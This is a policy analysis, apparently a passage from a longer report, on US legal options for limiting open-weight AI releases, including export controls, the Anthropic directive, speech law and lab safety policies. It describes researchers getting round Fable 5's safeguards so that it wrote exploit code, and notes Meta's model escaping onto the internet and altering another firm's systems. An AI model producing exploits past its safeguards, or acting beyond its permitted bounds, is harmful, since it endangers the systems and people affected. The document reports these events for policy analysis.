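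A short delay is a poor match for a trigger based on foreign closure. In the earlier example, a model did $10 million of harm a month (h) until a foreign equal appeared after T months. A delay of d months prevents harm only while no equal is available:

harm avoided = h × (d or T, whichever is shorter)

A six-month delay avoids $50 million of harm if an equal foreign model arrives after five months, and $60 million if a closure pushes its arrival back to 18 months. The closure hardly changes the benefit of the delay, but it raises the harm avoided by never publishing the model from $50 million to $180 million. Officials who think a six-month delay is worthwhile therefore have little reason to wait for a closure before asking for the delay, unless an equal foreign model is already out.

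A release threshold could bar publication of models above a certain level and allow the rest. If the level is an amount of training compute, small developers know before they start that the rule will not affect them. But such a threshold can miss even very large models, as the compute test in China's draft could. A threshold based on tested capability is closer to the danger, but a developer can't be sure a model will pass until after paying to train it. Officials could use compute to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide who may publish. They would need months to choose the tests, so they would have to start well before the trigger fired.

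The most restrictive measure is a license for each release. An official would have to approve every covered model before its release, so the government could block any of them, and even harmless ones could be delayed in a queue. If it worked like an export license, developers would also have to know who was receiving the model. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy the core of open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. A university lab can't vet everyone who visits Hugging Face and would probably stop publishing the models covered.

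### Why published weights escape export controls

Officials who needed to act quickly would probably turn first to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as goods. A company may need a license to send a controlled item abroad. It may also need one to release controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export.

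Export controls seem to suit model weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for these controls because the weights are the technology itself. Anyone abroad who downloads them has the whole model.

The obstacle is section 734.7 of the regulations, which excludes published software and technology. Once the public can get an item and pass it on freely, the regulations no longer apply to it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information. The exclusion is also practical, because requiring a license for a file that people everywhere already have would achieve little.

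The Biden administration kept the exclusion in January 2025 when it added model weights to the control list. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the administration's rule covered certain closed models but not published ones. BIS does not currently enforce the rule even for those closed models, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

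The exclusion is a regulation, so Commerce could change it without Congress. The department has made exceptions before, for some encryption software and, since 2020, for computer files that machines can use to make guns. A similar exception for the weights of models above a stated capability would let the department require a license before a developer posted them. Officials could draft the exception now and issue it when the trigger fired. Developers would almost certainly challenge it in court.

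### Imposing a license by letter

BIS can also require a license without writing a general rule, by sending a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters usually name specific customers, and a broader public rule often follows. Until June 2026, Commerce had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

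### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

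Accounts of the dispute differ. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the technique as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

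At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a license to give any foreign national access to either model, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

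Six days later, four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what the restriction's legal and factual basis was, what would end it, who would decide, and whether open-weight models already in public use had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive.

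On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). By then, Commerce had assessed the risk that the models would be diverted to others, and Lutnick had judged the safeguards adequate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days when a further letter on June 30 ended the license requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

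In return, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the marginal risk from the technique was close to zero.

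The shutdown also made some customers more interested in open models, which no government can switch off. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*, an AFP story, reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June. Most of that period preceded the directive, and closed models were also getting more expensive, so the shutdown can explain at most part of the fall.

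### Whether using a model counts as an export

When someone in another country asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only an answer. To restrict foreigners inside the United States, the Commerce Department would have to treat such access as a release of the model's technology. That would be a considerable stretch, according to the Harvard Law Review. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

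Commerce could respond that a rival can collect enough of a model's answers to train a similar one, a method called distillation. But an engineer can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, and the regulations do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could also argue that an answer that helped someone build controlled hacking software might itself be an export, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing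 law did not clearly cover such use.

The letter had other weaknesses. Lutnick cited section 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. But his letter restricted foreigners from every country. He also relied on a provision for emerging technologies, and the House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process the law requires for such technologies. Commerce ended the controls a week after the lawsuit, and no court seems to have ruled on any of these points.

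In November BIS issued a public rule regulating one kind of remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the rule as covering chips and certain foreign data centers that provide remote computing power. Remote access to computing power is different from access to a model.

The dispute over access would hardly matter for open weights, because a foreigner who downloads them receives the technology itself. Suppose Commerce sent an American lab a letter the day before the lab planned to publish its weights. The department might have better evidence of a military use than it had in June, since Chinese researchers with military ties have already used Meta's Llama. The lab would argue that posting the weights for everyone makes them published, and so outside the regulations. Commerce would argue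 that the exclusion for published material covers only what is already public. Both arguments are plausible, and the letter would at least delay the release while the two sides contested the point.

A letter is still a bad fit for a trigger, which should treat all developers alike. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after an earlier dispute, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. Developers could not have told from the June letter which models would be restricted next or what would get a restriction lifted.

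### The federal review and the September accord

The voluntary review that Trump ordered on June 2 could be extended more easily. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* names the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as responsible for the tests. The White House had postponed a signing in May because of worries about American competitiveness. The final order cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

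The review initially excluded open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, which were trying to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models.

MacCarthy uses Meta to show why the exclusion makes little sense. During a security test, a mistake by the testing company let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another firm's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing them is irreversible, yet under the exclusion it would spare the new model a government review.

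The White House could add open weights to the review without a new law, since companies take part by choice. Large companies would probably cooperate. MacCarthy calls the program voluntary in name only, because the government could impose export controls on companies that refuse. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June fits this view. The model went to a short list of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The threat of export controls might worry open-weight developers less, since they could claim the exclusion for published technology.

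The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, which uses the administration's term for all AI, is even further from a limit on releases. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for their internal controls due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors might catch a careless release, but they could not forbid a company from releasing a model it had prepared carefully. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December, is not among them.

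### Bills before Congress

None of the AI proposals in Congress seems to include a limit on open weights that would be held in reserve. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft released in June would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override some state laws. The Remote Access Security Act concerns the use of technology from abroad, so it would do little about weights that people can download and run themselves.

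In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

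This standard would be hard to meet for open weights. The government would have to win before publication, when nobody had yet misused the model, and much of the harm might come months later, after others had fine-tuned it. The word "catastrophic" would also exclude the moderate dangers for which a foreign trigger is most useful. Anthropic's bill could therefore serve as an emergency brake alongside a trigger policy, but not as the reserve measure.

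### What the Supreme Court has made harder

A president who did not want to wait for Congress might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to regulate various foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. But the act's Berman Amendment forbids controls on informational materials, which could include model weights. According to Harvard Law Review, the act is a shakier legal basis than the export regulations.

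In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the same act did not let the president impose tariffs. Three justices relied on the major questions doctrine, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Under this doctrine, courts are reluctant to read a sweeping power into a law unless Congress clearly granted it. Opponents could make the same objection if Commerce based a general licensing system for AI models on a few words about exports. Since 2024, judges have also had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, whereas they once often deferred to the agency. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

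### Whether weights are speech

Any limit on publishing weights also has to survive a First Amendment challenge, and lawyers disagree about whether the amendment applies. One Lawfare essay argues that weights generally express nothing, so a law against sharing dangerous ones regulates what they do rather than speech. Another argues that language models have a clear claim to being pure speech because they model expressive activity.

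How much the government has to prove depends on whether courts treat model weights as speech and how they view the limit. If they thought the limit targeted the content of speech, the government would need a compelling reason and would have to use the least restrictive means. If they thought it burdened speech only as a side effect, the government would need an important reason and a limit that fits it reasonably closely. If they decided weights are not speech, almost any rational reason would do.

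The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, needed a government license to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program. Bernstein sued and in 1999 won 2–1 before a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court. According to Lawfare, the court found the code expressive enough to be protected even though it also made a computer do something. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. A larger panel then agreed to rehear the case, which canceled the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

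In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code was protected speech, but accepted that the government could regulate code for what it does if the government's interest was strong enough. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted the program's function.

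Under these cases, the government has a stronger argument for restricting weights than for restricting source code. The majority in Bernstein's case stressed that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody reads a model's billions of parameters that way. But researchers study weights, and publishing them lets others check a result, so a court could find them partly expressive.

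*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to either approve a film or go to court within a short fixed period. In court, the government had to prove its case and the judge had to rule promptly. Courts also expect clear standards, so that officials can't refuse licenses arbitrarily.

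For weights, these protections might mean a published list of dangerous abilities, a 30-day deadline for the agency and a duty to justify any refusal before a judge. Lutnick's June letter had none of them. It applied "until further notice" and included no explanation of why the restriction was necessary. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could publish the weights and nobody could reverse the release, so the agency would need enough staff to finish every test on time.

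Congress could reduce the prior-restraint problem by banning the publication of models above a clear capability level and punishing violations afterward. Developers would then not need permission to publish. But the punishment would come only after the weights had spread, so it would have to be severe enough to deter companies from releasing them.

A foreign trigger could help the government in court by bringing the limit into force when it is easiest to defend. If weights count as speech, even intermediate scrutiny requires evidence that the limit would reduce harm. That is hard to show while people can download an equally capable Chinese model, and easier once Chinese companies have stopped publishing.

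### What could start today

The government can already ask developers for any of the lighter measures, and it might also be able to require them to give notice. Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. A president could issue a similar order, and opponents could again dispute whether the act authorizes it.

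| Measure | What officials could do today | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Request it, or try to require it under the Defense Production Act | A secure, lasting duty to report |
| Pre-release review | Add open weights to the voluntary review | Compulsory review |
| Delayed or staged release | Ask companies to agree | A compulsory waiting period |
| Release threshold | Try to narrow the export exclusion, with a high risk of losing in court | A ban above a tested capability |
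| License for each release | Send a letter to one company, with uncertain legal backing | A general licensing system |

Adding open weights to the federal review is the best of the immediate options. It needs no new law and would give officials test results before the trigger fired. It would not stop a developer determined to publish. A letter might delay one for a few weeks, but officials should save it for a release that testing has shown to be exceptionally dangerous.

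A lasting limit needs a statute, and Congress would have to pass it before the trigger fires. Rozenshtein was still describing the Remote Access Security Act as a bill five months after the House passed it, and five months was long enough for one US lab to publish several models. If Congress began work only after the trigger fired, the releases the limit was meant to stop would probably be public before the law took effect.

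## Earlier US export rules that changed with foreign supply

A law that tied American limits to foreign releases would have some precedent. US export law has long let controls depend on what foreigners can supply, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department applied the same idea to AI model weights. But under these rules, foreign supply was a reason to loosen controls. There is little precedent for a closure trigger, which would have to tighten controls when foreign supply ended.

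### The foreign availability test

If a foreign army can buy an equally good machine tool from another country, refusing to sell it an American one loses an American company a sale without protecting anyone. Export lawyers call this situation foreign availability. Where it existed, section 4(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, as printed in the *2012 US Code*, let a president keep a control only on evidence that dropping it would harm national security or foreign policy. The president also had to put strong emphasis on negotiations to end the foreign supply.

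The detailed procedure is in Part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. It covers only items that the government controls for national security reasons. The Commerce Department has to find that an item meets four criteria:

- **Available in fact:** the country in question makes the item or can get it from a third country.
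- **Foreign source:** the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity:** there is enough of the item to make the US control ineffective. For a country such as China, this means enough to meet its military needs.
- **Comparable quality:** the foreign item is similar in function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else that bears on the purpose of the control.

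Published weights would meet the first three criteria almost automatically, since anyone can download a copy and the supply never runs out. The dispute would be about comparable quality, which the regulation defines in relation to the control's purpose. If officials restricted a model because of its hacking ability, they would have to compare its hacking ability with that of foreign models. Kimi K3, for example, was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested.

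Anyone can ask for a review at any time by submitting reasonable evidence, such as a foreign catalog, a sample or an eyewitness account. A company whose license application was denied has 90 days to object on the grounds that the item is available abroad. Committees of technical advisers can also certify foreign availability, and the commerce secretary can start a review without a request.

The secretary has four months to decide a company's claim, and another month to publish the result. A committee's claim must be decided within 90 days, and reviews that the secretary starts have no deadline. If the secretary finds foreign availability, the department must remove the control or approve the license, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse the license or the president overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the supplier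 countries to end the supply. The president can extend it by up to a year if the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, the department must remove the control.

When the department decontrols an item, it must also decontrol similar items that are less capable. Otherwise, a company could be allowed to export its best machine but not last year's version.

These deadlines are long for AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after Kimi K3, so officials could spend the whole review comparing an American model with a Chinese one that already had a successor.

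There seems to be no public count of how often the procedure has changed a control. The regulation appears neglected. In May 2026 its list of controlled countries still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO allies, and it still set out how to consult CoCom, a Cold War export-control group that no longer exists. It also has a list of items that qualify for faster licensing because similar goods are available abroad, but the list is empty. This suggests that few companies have tried the procedure recently, though it doesn't prove that none ever won a case.

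Congress largely replaced the 1979 act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires officials to consider how foreign countries are developing emerging technologies when deciding which of those technologies to control. This duty is weaker than the one in Part 768 because no particular finding obliges officials to drop a control. It is also more flexible, since officials could treat the loss of a foreign supplier as a reason for a control or a new supplier as a reason against one.

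### How encryption controls loosened

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. Trying every 56-bit key takes 2^16 (about 65,000) times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export commercial products only if they used 40-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The law on arms exports did not require officials to consider foreign products. That November, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, where the foreign availability test would normally have applied.

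In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) stopped applying the foreign-availability test to encryption products. He wrote that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that courts could not examine the facts about foreign products without exposing classified information. The commerce secretary could consider foreign products but did not have to act on them.

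The controls nevertheless loosened quickly over the next four years:

| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Keys of 40 bits, as a general policy |
| Late 1996 | Keys of 56 bits, if the company promised to develop a key-recovery system within two years |
| December 1998 | Keys of 56 bits without that promise, and 128 bits or more to banks, health organizations and online merchants in 46 countries |
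| January 2000 | Keys of any length to non-government users, except in seven countries that the US listed as supporters of terrorism |
| October 2000 | Keys of any length to government users too, in the European Union and eight other countries |

A key-recovery system keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. From 1996 companies could export encryption with keys of any length if it included such a system, but the administration gradually stopped pushing for key recovery. Most of the later exports still needed a one-time technical review. The Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, set out the last two steps in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) and in a rule of the same name that October.

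Foreign products influenced this change mainly by giving American companies a good argument for it. The Congressional Research Service reported that companies found it impractical to build one version for Americans and a weaker one for export. They expected to lose customers as strong foreign encryption became easier to buy. The government replied that it should not help encryption spread, even if foreigners were selling it.

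The official explanation was not entirely consistent. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) stated that the controls could work because few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and most of them shared American security concerns. It also acknowledged that foreign companies were continuing to develop such products, and described the new policy as a response to the international market that would keep American industry in the lead. The second explanation is close to what the companies had been arguing.

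The administration also faced other pressures to loosen the controls. House and Senate committees approved bills in 1999 to do so, though two House committees rewrote one of them to make it much more restrictive, and neither bill became law. The Ninth Circuit had ruled for Bernstein four months before the administration announced its largest step. Online shops and banks also needed strong encryption. It is impossible to say how much of the change foreign products alone caused, but no legal test required it.

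By the end, officials rarely refused a sale. In fiscal year 1999 they handled 1,749 license applications. They approved 1,517, denied 20 (about 1 percent) and returned the other 212 without a decision. These figures don't include sales for which companies never sought a license because they expected a refusal.

The United States also tried to reduce the foreign supply. In December 1998 it and 32 other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict exports of mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. Until then, members could exempt such software from controls whatever its key length, which the department called a loophole. The agreement also ended controls on keys of 56 bits or less. Each country would apply it under its own laws. The United States did not respond by tightening its own controls, and about a year later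 it let American companies sell encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The closest precedent for a rule about open-weight models is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. Companies would need a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The bureau would normally refuse a license, except for companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries. Many of these companies could avoid the license requirement if they stored the weights securely.

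BIS chose the 10^26 threshold partly because of foreign supply. Companies had already stored weaker models around the world, and foreigners could get similar ones from non-American developers, so BIS expected a control on weaker models to fail. Companies could not have used the Part 768 procedure to make this argument later, because Part 768 covers only national security controls and BIS based the new control on regional stability and anti-terrorism. Any allowance for foreign models therefore had to be in the rule itself.

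#### The exemption for published weights

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted all published weights. BIS said that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that, for now, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It cited NTIA's 2024 report and promised to keep watching for greater risks. Even the security conditions for foreign data centers included a clause protecting the intentional publication of weights, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies.

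Companies could also train a published model further and keep the result private. The new model stayed outside the control if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the floating limit described below, whichever was higher.

#### The floating limit

Note 2 to the control is the most relevant provision for a trigger. It exempted closed models that were not meaningfully more powerful than those anyone could already download. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal the weights of a closed model if they could download a more powerful one for free.

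To apply the note, officials would first find the most capable published model, judged by a combination of widely used tests. The model could come from any country. They would then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods. If that number is N, the control began at

L = max(10^26, N)

A closed model trained with fewer than L operations needed no license. Companies could use official guidance to determine whether a model was below this limit, or ask BIS for a ruling. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department could also publish technical opinions.

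The table shows how L would have changed after a stronger foreign release. All the numbers are invented. The last column tracks one closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Event | Operations needed to match the best published model (N) | Where the control begins (L) | Does the American model need a license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Yes |
| A Chinese lab publishes a stronger model | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | No |
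| Researchers find a way to match it with half the operations | Still 3 × 10^26 under the rule | 3 × 10^26 | No |
| Chinese labs stop publishing | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | No |

The Chinese release removes the export control on the American model. It also raises the limit on how much further training a company could give a published model, from 2.5 × 10^25 operations to 7.5 × 10^25.

L could rise but not fall. The third row follows from Note 2, under which the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements." BIS added this wording so that companies could rely on an exemption once they had it. In the fourth row, L does not change because the Chinese model remains published even if its developer never releases another.

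#### Two weaknesses in the limit

BIS explained Note 2 as an exemption for closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, but the note's text is based on the number of training operations, which can give a different result. The imagined Chinese model in the earlier discussion of China's draft controls took only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Even if it beat every closed model in the world, L would stay at 10^26, because developers could match it with the same small number of operations. A weaker American model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^26 operations would still need a license. Foreign open models would therefore have loosened the control less if they were trained more efficiently.

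The choice of tests could cause the opposite error. A foreign model with high general scores but little hacking ability could have ended controls on an American closed model that was much better at hacking. Part 768 avoids this error by comparing the qualities that made the item worth controlling.

#### Why the rule never took effect

Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025. Shortly before that date, the head of BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. BIS also planned to publish a formal withdrawal and write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries it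 placed in a lower tier.

These objections had little to do with the floating limit, so the withdrawal is not evidence that such a limit would fail. There is also no evidence that it would work, because no company ever had to follow it. Officials never had to name the most capable published model or defend an estimate of N against a company that wanted a higher one.

### Whether any control has tightened automatically

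None of these rules automatically tightened a control when foreign supply disappeared. Part 768 comes closest. If BIS learns that an item it once found available abroad no longer is, it may review the finding and recommend a change, and the commerce secretary then decides. BIS does not have to start this review and has no deadline for finishing it. Companies also have little reason to ask for one, since the result would be a new limit on their own exports.

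The loss of foreign supply has a firmer legal effect when the president has overridden a finding. If a foreign government then agrees to cut off the supply, the United States can keep its control. The agreement only prevents an existing control from ending.

Under the Diffusion rule, a closure would have stopped the limit from rising, leaving the rule stricter than it would otherwise have been. Suppose American labs had moved on to closed models trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. If Chinese labs had kept publishing, their next release might have raised L to 9 × 10^26 and exempted those models from licensing. After a closure, L would have stayed at 3 × 10^26 and the models would have needed licenses, without anyone having to prove that a closure had happened.

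There is a good reason for the asymmetry. Officials apply the foreign availability test to items they have already judged dangerous enough to control, and a foreign supplier shows that the control is not working. If that supplier disappears, this shows only that a control could work, not that the item is dangerous. A closure trigger that imposed a limit without testing American models would skip the judgment of danger that comes first in every other case.

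### Turning a closure into the end of an exemption

Congress could avoid the need for automatic tightening by limiting open-weight releases now and exempting every American model that is no more capable than the best foreign model already published. The exemption would keep expanding as long as Chinese labs kept improving their open models. If they stopped, the threshold would stay where it was, and new American models would gradually become too capable to qualify.

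This design would loosen a control in response to foreign supply, as export law has done before. It would also fix the flaw in Withers's 2024 suggestion, which would let the ceiling keep rising if Chinese labs improved their models in private. Officials would not have to decide whether a missing release meant that a lab had stopped releasing open-weight models or was only delayed.

A trigger-based limit on open-weight models would need to change parts of the Diffusion rule's design. The exemption should depend only on foreign releases, because otherwise each American model that passed review and was published would raise the limit for the next one. Officials should also compare models by their tested abilities, particularly dangerous ones, rather than by the number of operations used to train them.

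The main drawback is that the limit would apply immediately to any American model ahead of the foreign ones. If the exemption were based on the general index that Raschka used, Amazon's Ergo would easily qualify. But an American model that scored 345, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, would face the limit even if a Chinese lab was likely to match it within three months, in which case the limit would do little good.

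Congress could reduce this problem by setting the ceiling somewhat above the best foreign model. With a margin of 20 points, the ceiling would now be 357, and the model that scored 345 would not be restricted. After a closure, the ceiling would stay at 357 until another foreign developer published a model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A wider margin would interfere less with American developers while Chinese labs were still publishing, but it would also let the American developers release more powerful models after a closure.

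## Writing a trigger that will be believed

A trigger is credible if people expect officials to apply it once its condition is met and not before. Labs that doubt officials will ever apply the rule will keep preparing releases it would forbid, while labs that fear a limit at any moment may give up on open weights long before the condition is met. Foreign governments will ignore a rule that looks like a bluff, and may try to manipulate one whose outcome they can control.

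No government seems to have used a trigger of this kind for AI. AI companies have written similar rules for themselves, but the best-known one lasted less than two and a half years.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model gains a stated ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. In an example from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), the "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may offer the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both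 may not deploy the model or even keep it.

Publishing the weights would break both promises, so the commitment rules out open release of such a model, no matter what other countries have published.

The hard part is finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, and check whether they built the weapon more often than a group without the model. Nobody can safely run that, so developers mostly use quick tests that are easier than the real task. A model that fails one of these tests probably can't do the real task, but passing doesn't prove that it can. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests show that a model is getting close to the tripwire.

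Regulators could enforce such commitments too. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, several scholars proposed a blueprint in 2024 that would match possible government responses to conditions such as a specific model capability or demonstrated harm.

### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company removed that promise on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called the old rule a binary trigger and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

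Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had kept the easier part of its promise, adding stronger safeguards as its models improved, but it withdrew its commitment to pause before it ever had to do so. Many outsiders who follow the company closely regard this as a broken commitment, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some now consider all such promises by AI labs worthless.

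Anthropic could do this because it had written the rule itself, and its board could approve a new one. By May 26, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. An executive order has the same weakness, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order on AI, but a statute is harder to undo.

The episode also supports including a foreign condition. If the US limited open weights unconditionally, American companies could raise the same objection that defeated Anthropic's pause by pointing to Chinese rivals that kept publishing. A limit that started only after those rivals had stopped would be easier to keep.

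### Clauses that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 replaces the pause with commitments that depend on what competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, such as ones that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
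- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it does.

If a careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic may then justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks. It must publish a comparison with those competitors, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision if this argument plays a major role.

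OpenAI added a more explicit clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

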